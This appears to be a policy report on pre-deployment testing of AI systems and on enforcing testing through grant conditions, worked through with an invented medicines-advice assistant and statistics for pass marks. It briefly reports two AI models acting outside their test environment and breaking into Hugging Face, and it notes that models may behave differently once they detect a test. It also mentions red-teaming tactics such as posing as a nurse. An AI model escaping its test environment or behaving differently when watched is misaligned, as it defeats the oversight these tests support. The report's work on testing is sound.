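# Pre-deployment testing standards for AI systems and their enforcement through funding conditions

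## Testing, standards and funding conditions: the background

Pre-deployment testing checks whether an AI system is safe and works well enough before anyone releases it or puts it to use. A testing standard is a published document that sets out what testers must test, by what method, and how they report or judge the results. Most such standards are voluntary, so a developer may follow one fully, in part or not at all, unless a law, contract or grant requires compliance. A funder, such as a government agency, research council or foundation, can require it by writing the standard into the terms of a grant. Compliance then becomes a funding condition, a term that the grantee (the organisation that takes the money) must satisfy to receive or keep the funds.

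Suppose a city health department has a two-year grant of $1,000,000 to deploy an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The assistant runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Patients ask it whether to take a tablet with food, what to do about a missed dose, or whether two drugs are safe together. The main hazard is dangerous advice. For example, a patient might ask about doubling a dose, get a confident yes, and end up in hospital. Testing the assistant before launch will cost $60,000, or 6% of the grant. The department, the grant and all the figures are invented, here and later in the report.

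A department with a launch date and a fixed budget could easily spend $60,000 on something other than testing. This is a large part of the reason to make the testing a condition of the grant rather than just recommend it.

### Testing a model and testing a system

The model is the trained component that turns a question into an answer. The system is everything the patient deals with, including the model, the instructions the department gives it, the drug database it consults, the filters on its output, the web page, and the route to a human pharmacist. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for teams in the UK public sector, reserves "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model. Few people elsewhere are so strict about the terms, and "testing" can refer to both as long as it is clear what is being tested.

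The distinction matters because a good result for the model does not guarantee a good result for the system. The invented department's model might answer written pharmacology questions almost perfectly, but the assistant can still hurt someone if the drug database is a year out of date, or if the page cuts off the last line of a long answer, where the warning was. Conversely, a mediocre model may be safe enough inside a system that lets it answer only from approved leaflets and passes all other questions to a pharmacist.

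Models are worth testing on their own partly because many organisations build on the same model and can share the results, and partly because some questions concern only the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, looks for capabilities that bear on national security. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed for this work, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Testers have good reason to remove safeguards when they want to know the worst a model could do. But a funder paying for a particular service in a particular place mostly needs to know what will happen to the people there, such as patients in one city, and that requires testing with the safeguards set as those people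 will encounter them.

Two features of AI make it harder to test than ordinary software. First, its outputs are partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. One correct reply therefore proves very little, and testers have to estimate how often the system goes wrong. Second, the system changes when a supplier releases a new version of the model or the department adds new data, so the old results describe an earlier version. The UK framework's remedy is to retest after every such change, which means that pre-deployment testing happens more than once in the life of a system.

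### What counts as a standard

The UK framework states that it is not "a rigid standard", and strictly speaking it is not a standard at all. The usual definition comes from ISO/IEC (2004), a general vocabulary of standardisation that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) confirmed as current in February 2026. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's national standards body, HZN, quotes it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Under this definition, a company's own safety policy is not a standard, however strict it is, because it was not established by consensus. The health department's test plan does not qualify either, because it was written for a single assistant and not for repeated use.

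In AI, people use "standard" more loosely, for almost any published document that sets out tests. A funder can make such a document binding as easily as a standard in the strict sense, but gives up the assurance that developers, users and other affected parties debated the text in committee before anyone had to follow it.

Standards also differ in what they govern, and a funder who picks the wrong type can get full compliance and still have a dangerous product. A test-method standard specifies how to run a test, so that two laboratories testing the same system get comparable results, but it does not define a passing result. A performance standard sets the level that the system must reach. A single document can do both. In an early edition of the vocabulary, ISO (1976), a technical specification may set levels of performance or safety and may include test methods as well. A management-system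 standard covers how an organisation runs itself, for example who is responsible for risks, what records staff keep and how often managers review them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known one for AI.

If the condition in the invented grant names only a management-system standard, the department can keep exemplary records and still have an assistant that tells patients to double their dose. If it names only a test method, the department can run the test properly, honestly report a terrible result and still launch. If it names only a performance level, the department can choose easy questions to reach it. A condition aimed at dangerous advice needs both a test method and a performance level, and good management is a useful addition.

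HZN's glossary classes standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations as "normative documents" because they all provide rules or guidance for activities or their results. They differ in force: a guideline only recommends, while a law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. A standard may use the word "shall" throughout, but it binds nobody until a law, a contract or a grant refers to it. A single line, such as "The assistant must pass the tests in standard X before any patient uses it", brings in the whole of standard X. This is why funders with few technical staff find standards attractive, and why they should read a standard before referring to it.

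### Grants, contracts and cooperative agreements

Governments fund work through several legal instruments, and the choice of instrument affects how closely they can watch the work. *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (United States Code, 2021) distinguishes three instruments by their main purpose and the agency's expected involvement. A federal agency uses a procurement contract when the main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It uses a grant when the main purpose is to transfer something of value to a recipient for a public purpose authorised by law, and when it doesn't expect to be substantially involved in the work. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency does expect substantial involvement.

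The medicines assistant could fall under any of them. An agency that wanted the assistant for patients in its own clinics would buy it under a contract. An agency that paid a city to run one for the city's patients, and left the work to the city, would make a grant. If the agency's specialists would help design the tests and review each version with the city, the agency would use a cooperative agreement.

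The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's purchasing, issued a contract clause in the autumn of 2026 that gives the government explicit power to inspect the AI it buys. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may run automated assessments of a contractor's language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, among other things, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens the safeguards or degrades performance. But the clause applies only when the federal government is buying AI. It doesn't cover a city that deploys an assistant with grant money, even if the model and the risk to patients are the same.

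For a grant, comparable powers have to come from other sources. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) lists the sources of authority in descending order: the statute that created the programme; federal regulations, including the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for grants; and the agency's own guidance and the terms of the individual award. A testing condition will usually belong to the lowest level, so an agency can write it quickly, but statutes and regulations can override it. Agencies have the most discretion to add one in competitive grants, where they choose the recipients.

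eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), a continuously updated online version of the Uniform Guidance, uses "contract" in a narrower sense, to mean the agreement through which a grantee buys things with the grant. For example, a city health department is unlikely to train its own language model, so it will buy access from a company, and that purchase is a contract in this sense. The funder's condition binds the department, but it binds the company only if the department writes the duty into the contract.

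### From hazard to payment

Testing, standards and funding are connected in six steps. First, someone identifies a hazard, which is a harm the system could do. A requirement then creates a duty to address that hazard, and a test measures whether the system meets the requirement. The test produces evidence, which an assessor, the person or body that judges compliance, compares with the requirement. The funder makes or withholds payment based on that assessment.

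| Link | In the invented grant | What breaks if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Patients may get dangerous advice about medicines | Testers measure what is easy to measure, such as speed or spelling |
| Requirement | The grant's terms set a limit on dangerous advice | Nobody has a duty to act on a bad result |
| Test | Testers put medicines questions to the finished assistant and count the dangerous answers | The department can offer only its word that the assistant is safe |
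| Evidence | The department keeps the questions, answers and scores | No outsider can check the result |
| Assessment | A competent person compares the evidence with the limit | A failing report goes into a file and nobody notices |
| Payment | The funder releases or withholds money on the assessor's finding | The department can fail, launch anyway and lose nothing |

The UK framework covers the middle of this chain well. Under it, testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets that evidence, and assurance gives confidence in the system, after which a senior official decides whether to go ahead. A funding condition adds an outside party at the end who has a reason to look at the evidence and can make failure expensive.

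Real programmes have failed at different points. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, collects several American cases. One programme lacked a requirement. The Department of Housing and Urban Development set few rules on a grant meant to protect public housing residents, and local officials bought facial recognition cameras that they used to watch and evict those residents. The National Institute of Justice did have a test in its contest to forecast which offenders would commit new crimes, but researchers argued that the scoring rewarded entrants for exploiting the metrics with trivial solutions that could never work in practice.

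The case most relevant to funding conditions is the Department of Justice's grants for predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The grants required recipients to obey civil rights law, but senators found that the department had failed to check whether the grantees' use of AI complied. Without that check, the requirement was close to worthless. The memo argues for more oversight using cases chosen to support it, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but this case does show that writing a condition into a grant agreement is not enough on its own.

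### The position in late 2026

In the United States, much of the testing of the most capable models rests on voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The government has since been building another process for advanced AI, but many of its details remained confidential in August, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). A city could not learn from any of this whether its medicines assistant gives safe advice, because CAISI's agreements concern the models themselves, and mainly their implications for national security.

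Federal grants are a large and mostly unused means of setting standards for AI. *DOGE Interference in Federal Grantmaking Adds Burden, Uncertainty, and Risk*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington research institute, puts competitive federal grants at about $130 billion a year on average and cooperative agreements at nearly $50 billion. Only some of that money pays for AI, and *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) found that even the funding notices that mention AI seldom set criteria or restrictions for it. When FAS's memo appeared, no government-wide rule had filled that gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to adopt responsible practices, but the policies that implemented it exempted grant spending.

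The general rules for federal grants are unsettled. On May 29, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed rewriting the Uniform Guidance. None of the changes that the Congressional Research Service highlights deals with AI testing, but one would let an agency end a grant whenever it decides that doing so is in its interest. That would matter to any grantee deciding whether the funding is secure enough to justify the cost of a testing condition. A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 blocks the rewrite through December 11, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) explains. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, urges scientists to write to their members of Congress before that date. In the first week of December the existing text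 still applies, but anyone drafting a condition now will need to check which version is in force on the day they sign the award.

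## Deciding which systems must be tested, for what, and when

Under any version of the grant rules, a funder has to settle the scope of a testing condition before writing it. The decisions are easiest in a fixed order. First, the funder's team identifies the harms the system could cause and how it could cause each one. Next, it assigns the system to a risk tier, a class of systems that face the same testing duties because they could do similar harm. Finally, it lists the properties to test and sets the point by which testers must finish. A team that starts with the tests will probably choose the ones it already knows how to run.

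### From harms to a list of tests

"Dangerous advice" is too vague to test, so it helps to write a scenario, a short account of how the harm would happen. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers of the most advanced models to write one for every serious risk they identify, and the method works for small systems too. In the invented grant, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The drug database has no entry for that pair, the model treats the missing entry as a sign of safety, and the patient takes the ibuprofen and bleeds. With this scenario, testers can check whether the database is complete, what the model does when a search finds nothing, and whether the page would have referred this patient to a pharmacist.

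The invented department's analysis produces five hazards.

| Hazard | How the assistant could cause it | Property to test |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | A patient asks about doubling a missed dose and the model agrees | Accuracy of dose advice, including when the patient presses for a yes |
| Harmful combination of drugs | The database lacks an interaction, or the model ignores it | Accuracy of the whole system with the live database |
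| Delay in urgent care | A patient describes an allergic reaction and gets general information | Handover to emergency services or a pharmacist |
| Worse advice for some patients | A question in Spanish, or with a misspelt drug name, gets a wrong answer | Difference in error rates between groups |
| Loss of privacy | One patient's medicines appear in another's conversation | Security of stored conversations |

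The team can then use a general checklist to find what it forgot. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the UK public-sector framework, lists accessibility as a quality attribute, but the department's table omits it. A patient who relies on a screen reader may miss a warning that sighted patients can see. *Statement 26*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, recommends tracing test cases against requirements and risks to look for gaps. If no test traces back to the table's fourth row, the team will not learn before launch that the assistant fails Spanish speakers.

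The UK framework also suggests basing the tier on a system's effects on legal rights and safety, its scale of use, and how new the technology is. It calls for exhaustive testing of systems that could endanger lives and lighter checks for something like a typo corrector. Writing a rule that sorts thousands of systems its author will never see remains the harder problem.

### Drawing the line by use

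White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sorts AI systems by what they do. It governs federal agencies' own AI, not a city's grant-funded assistant, but a funder can borrow its categories. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect areas such as civil rights, access to services, or health and safety. Fifteen kinds of use are presumed to be high-impact, among them patient diagnosis and treatment, crime forecasting, and decisions about benefits. Officials can decide that a particular system doesn't meet the definition, but they must document the decision and the agency must publish a summary. A system can still be high-impact if a human reviews its output.

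Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact systems. They must test each system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. They must also assess the system's impact, monitor it after launch, train its operators, provide human oversight, give people a way to appeal and collect public feedback. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system. Its chief AI officer may waive a practice, but only if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

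Earlier US policy had separate categories for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety. M-25-21 merged them, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. Officials no longer have to argue about which category a system belongs in. But a benefits calculator and a surgical robot are now assessed under the same seven headings, and the depth of testing depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies them.

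Sorting systems by use catches a dangerous application even when the underlying model is small and old. But the phrase "principal basis" lets an agency argue that its software only informed a caseworker's decision, even if the caseworker nearly always follows the software. Such a system can then fall outside the tier, although the memorandum acknowledges elsewhere that AI can create risks when it merely informs a decision. A rule about uses is also hard to apply when a developer is about to release a general-purpose model, because nobody knows yet what people will do with it.

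The EU's AI Act has use-based rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, but they don't apply yet. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Drawing the line by computing power and capability

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is less capable than presumed. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before there is a finished model to test. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning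 that a model will cross the threshold.

Whether a developer is in scope depends mainly on compute, but the tests concern capability. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, developers define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, so they have to describe a more dangerous model before they have one they want to sell. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

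A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would fall on 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the threshold covers far more models than intended, each will probably be examined less thoroughly.

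Sorting by compute identifies powerful models before anyone has chosen a use for them, but it misses ordinary models put to dangerous uses. The Code's safety chapter covers models, not the systems that people build from them. Its four named risks don't include a wrong dose from the medicines assistant, an error that even a model far below the frontier could make.

### Drawing the line by field

In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed compulsory evaluation before release for a much narrower class of systems, namely advanced biological models, which work with data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. The requirement would cover models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large quantities of biological data. It would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that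 is not widely accessible, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. Evaluators would look for the ability to make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. Where a direct test would be dangerous, they could use a harmless pathogen instead.

The data criterion is the best part of the proposal because it can catch a small model that a pure compute rule would miss. The compute criterion, set at 10²⁶ operations, is more doubtful. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report biological models above 10²³ operations, a threshold a thousand times lower. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers have since built genomic models above that lower threshold. Such a model could stay well below 10²⁶ and escape evaluation unless its data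 were sensitive. General-purpose models that help with laboratory work could also escape, and Bloomfield and colleagues want regulators to have some freedom to widen the definition as the technology changes.

They also want the duty to apply regardless of who funds the model, because companies build many of the leading models. This limits what funding conditions can achieve, since a condition on public grants could bind a university laboratory but leave a company free to release a similar model untested.

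Of these three approaches, only sorting by use covers the medicines assistant. The department places it in the top tier, equivalent to "high-impact", because patients will act on its answers, often without speaking to a clinician, and a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. It would belong in that tier even if it were called an information service. A funder that pays for a service should sort by use. One that pays to train a new model has no settled use to examine, so it needs to sort by capability or field.

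### The burden on harmless research

Any tier will include some harmless projects, which will spend time and money on tests they didn't need. France and Germany pushed for a higher EU compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar point about science, arguing that trying to control a vast swath of AI research would probably do more harm than good.

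Some rules exempt research. M-25-21 leaves out basic and applied research unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency, and the AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research. Such exemptions work well when the harm depends on deployment. For example, a medicines assistant that never leaves the laboratory can't mislead a patient. But they work badly for a biological model that could help someone make a pathogen, since a university's version is as dangerous as a company's once anyone can download it. In that field, narrow criteria are safer than a blanket exemption.

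Another option is to lighten duties, as the Code does by letting small companies put less detail in their reports. It also drops some duties for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. To qualify, the model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most slightly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no known feature that materially increases the risk. A funder could similarly reduce duties for a grantee that makes small changes to a system it has already tested.

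The cost of testing should also be in proportion to the harm the system could cause. Spending $60,000 to test an assistant for a whole city's patients is reasonable, but the same bill would end a $50,000 student project that sorts library catalogues, for no benefit. A small project that is dangerous still needs testing it may not be able to afford, so the funder should pay for it or accept that the system won't be deployed.

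### What counts as release

A condition that requires testing "before release" can lead to disputes over when release happens, because developers can use a model internally before they sell it. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Other internal use can still do damage. According to Gao, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A duty that begins at release can come too late for such an incident. The Code partly covers the earlier period by requiring lighter evaluations at "trigger points" during development, which developers can define by, for example, elapsed time, training compute or the number of people with access.

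Staged release also makes it unclear when a system counts as released. Giving a system to a few vetted users first is a sensible precaution, and the Code lists it as a safety measure, but for those users the release has already happened. M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Under this exemption, people should be able to opt in where possible, and agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption may be fine for software that sorts documents, but a patient in a ten-person pilot can take a double dose just as easily as one in a citywide service. The invented grant therefore requires the department to finish testing before the assistant answers any patient, including a volunteer in a pilot. Staff can try it on made-up questions at any time.

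The deadline matters most for open weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a developer that publishes them can't recall the copies. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, tried to prevent misuse by leaving out of its training data any viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. They then published the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses came from a benign family, but the work showed how easily outsiders could undo the precaution. Testing has to finish before the weights are published, and it should include versions that testers have modified in ways an outsider would have the resources to repeat.

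### Building on someone else's model

Most grantees will build on a model that another organisation trained, and each side can easily assume that the other has done the testing. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that, under the EU guidelines, the original developer generally keeps the duties that attach to the model, and the organisation that builds a system from it takes on the duties for the system. An organisation that modifies a model becomes responsible as a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then only for the modification. A health department that writes instructions and connects a database uses far less compute than that.

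The same division makes sense for a grant. The developer should test for dangers the model poses in any use, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, because it has the access and usually the specialists. The grantee should test the finished system on the questions its own users will ask, since the developer doesn't know the city's patients or its drug database. A grantee without access to the model should still test. M-25-21 tells agencies in that position to query the service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and get the results. For the medicines assistant, the department should do the querying itself, so that it tests the whole system and doesn't have to trust the supplier's account.

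The grantee will still need information from the developer. EU law requires developers to give builders documentation on matters such as the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. The Commission's summary of that documentation doesn't mention safety test results, and developers of open-source models may be exempt from providing the documentation if the model poses no systemic risk. The department should therefore ask for the test results before it chooses a supplier.

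### When to test again

M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as a change to the system, or to the context in which people use it, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. This can happen even when the system stays the same. For example, an assistant that passed its tests with adult patients might later be used by parents asking about a baby's dose, which those tests did not cover.

The Code more specifically requires developers to revisit their assessment after material changes such as further training, access to new tools, more computing power for producing answers, or new uses. They must also revisit it after serious incidents or near misses, including those involving a similar model, and after advances in testing that cast doubt on the earlier results. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers a reassessment, it must finish the reassessment before releasing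 the change, but it can reuse any parts of the old one that still hold.

A condition that asks for retesting whenever the grantee adopts a "new model" would miss many of these changes. Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the original developer never creates a new model, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out. The product name can stay the same while the answers change. The invented grant lists events instead:

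- **A change to the model version, instructions or filters:** the department repeats the full set of medicines questions.
- **A change to the drug database:** a new supplier means a full repeat, while routine additions need only a check of the affected drugs.
- **A new tool, such as the power to order refills:** the department redoes the hazard analysis first, because the assistant can now cause harm without the patient doing anything.
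- **A new group of users or a new language:** testers add questions from that group.
- **An incident or near miss, here or in another city with a similar assistant:** testers try to reproduce the failure and look for others like it.

The department can act on a change of model version only if it learns of the change in time, so it should choose a supplier that gives notice of updates and lets it keep using the old version until the new one has passed testing.

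## Setting test procedures, sample sizes and pass marks

Two honest testers could work from the department's list of hazards and still reach opposite verdicts. One asks 30 textbook questions, once each, and finds nothing wrong. The other asks 600 questions from real patients, presses for a yes whenever the assistant hesitates, and finds nine dangerous answers. A testing standard has to define the procedure closely enough that both testers would do roughly the same thing, and require enough trials that luck doesn't determine the result.

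### What the specification must settle

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested, so testers need to record exactly what they tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends logging the model version, the company that serves it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. The serving company matters because two companies can offer the same model with materially different abilities, for instance if one has compressed the weights to save money. To check for such differences, the guide recommends running a few questions first and comparing the scores with published ones. When testing a whole system, testers also need to record the grantee's instructions to the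 model, the filters and the date of the database.

The specification should also set out where the test questions come from, how many there are and who may see them beforehand. Questions that leaked into a model's training data can inflate its score. Exam-style questions can also mislead because patients write differently, so the test should include messages like "forgot my pill this morning can i take 2 now".

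Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where too little effort makes a model look safer than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's Code of Practice as requiring elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Testers might give the model more computing power per answer, add tools or train it further. Tests of everyday service should instead reproduce real conditions. If testers reword a patient's muddled question until the assistant understands it, they aren't measuring how well the assistant would serve patients in practice.

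Testers who adjust prompts or settings need to do so on questions that are not in the final test. The International Network suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, whose questions nobody looks at until tuning is finished. It describes tuning on the final questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and in a pass-or-fail test the absolute number of final questions matters much more, as the arithmetic below shows.

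A standard also needs adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail, because ordinary questions won't reveal every fault. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the success rate of attacks varies from session to session, and that the attacks should fit the system's field. For example, someone testing a medicines assistant should claim to be a nurse, or insist that a doctor approved a double dose. Asking it for a computer virus would reveal little about its advice on tablets. Red teaming finds faults to fix, but because the attackers choose their questions, the department can't use their success rate to estimate how often ordinary patients will get a dangerous answer. It needs a random sample of questions for that.

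Safeguards need separate tests in which testers deliberately break part of the system, for example by deleting a drug from a copy of the database. Testers learn little about the safeguards if they only see the system when everything is working.

The scoring rule can greatly change a test result. Suppose a model solves a hard chemistry problem in 20% of its attempts. If testers give it five attempts and count any success as a pass, it has a 67% chance of passing. If they require at least three successes, its chance is about 6%. Counting any success suits a test of whether an attacker who keeps trying could get a dangerous recipe. For medicines advice, the department should count every dangerous answer, because a patient who gets one may not ask again.

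The rules for analysis have to be in writing before anyone sees a result. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments, and even on draft reports, before they start working with the model. Without it, a team can drop awkward questions as "unclear" or rerun the test. A system with only a 5% chance of passing a test has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A standard should therefore require testers to report every attempt and to use new questions after a failure.

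Finally, the report should include complete logs of questions, answers and grades, and state the uncertainty, so that an outsider can redo the analysis. A model's output sometimes includes a comment that it seems to be taking a test, though a model may also detect a test without any such comment. The International Network wants evaluators to report these comments because a model that makes them may behave differently with real users.

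### What the published documents cover

In the United States, the closest thing to a manual is NIST's AI 800 series. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The comment period closed in March, and in July the International Network was still using the draft as the basis for its own guide. NIST released a companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, in February.

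Two newer NIST drafts cover what benchmarks can't. An August draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests, according to the American National Standards Institute's announcement *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment from November 24 to February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it, for example with only an internet search. CAISI, the NIST centre behind this work, is called CAISSI in the newest documents.

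The international counterpart is the ISO/IEC 42119 series. Part 2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), applies an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers use the risks to choose which types of test to run, including tests of the data and of the model. Part 2 also describes coverage measures, which record how much of a system the tests have exercised. Part 3 deals with verification and validation, part 7 with red teaming and part 8 with systems that generate text from text prompts. Part 2 was published first, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) by SGS, a certification company. Part 2 costs 159 Swiss francs, so a funder that requires it should let grantees charge the cost to the grant.

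The EU Code's shorter rules require internal validity (the result isn't caused by a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. In framework text derived from the Code, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) also lists safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

| Part of the specification | NIST drafts and the International Network | ISO/IEC 42119 | EU Code |
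|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Log version, provider, code and settings | Standard templates for test documents | Enough detail to reproduce the result |
| Test material | Define the property first, then choose benchmarks | Choose types of test according to risk | Conditions that resemble real use |
| Elicitation | Tune on separate questions and log every change | No separate heading in part 2 | State of the art, matched to likely misusers |
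| Adversarial testing | Outside the scope of the network's guide | Part 7 | Open-ended testing for surprises |
| Analysis | Report uncertainty, with statistical models in AI 800-3 | Coverage measures | Safety margins |
| Pass mark | None | None in part 2 | Developers define their own risk tiers |

A funder could assemble a respectable test procedure from these documents, but would still have to decide how many trials to run and how many failures to allow.

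### How many trials a pass needs

Let *p* be the true rate of dangerous answers, and suppose that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of a safe answer in one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The funder wants a clean result to be unlikely if the rate is as high as *p*. With the usual limit of 5%, the condition is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For a failure rate of 1%, *n* must be at least 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so proving a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

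A pass supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. This means that a system with a rate of 1% or more would pass at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this system has a 95% chance of being safe enough, because that chance also depends on how safe such systems usually are.

The zero-failure test is simple and hard to dispute, but it often fails good systems. If an assistant's true failure rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the permitted rate, its chance of passing all 299 trials is 0.998²⁹⁹, or about 55%. After a few such failures, developers would reasonably conclude that the results depended largely on luck.

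The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few failures. The chance of at most *c* failures in *n* trials is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials fail. Setting *p* at 1% and looking for the smallest *n* that keeps this sum at or below 5% gives three tests with the same protection for patients:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
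|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |

With two failures allowed in 628 trials, the good assistant passes about 87% of the time, but the test needs slightly more than twice as many trials as the zero-failure test. The zero-failure test doesn't require a safer system, because with fewer trials, a system that fails occasionally has fewer chances to do so. A funder may still find it awkward to announce that it "allows" two dangerous answers.

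Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before they start. Suppose a system can pass with no failures in 299 trials, at most one in 473 or at most two in 628. Each rule on its own would pass a system with a 1% failure rate at most 5% of the time. If a team starts with 299 trials and extends the test to 473 and then 628 each time the system misses the pass mark, that system will pass about 9% of the time.

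All of this assumes that the trials are a random sample of the questions that matter. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the announcement of AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Patients will ask questions that aren't in the test, so the department needs to measure generalised accuracy, and it can't do that with 628 questions chosen for convenience.

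### Asking the same question ten times

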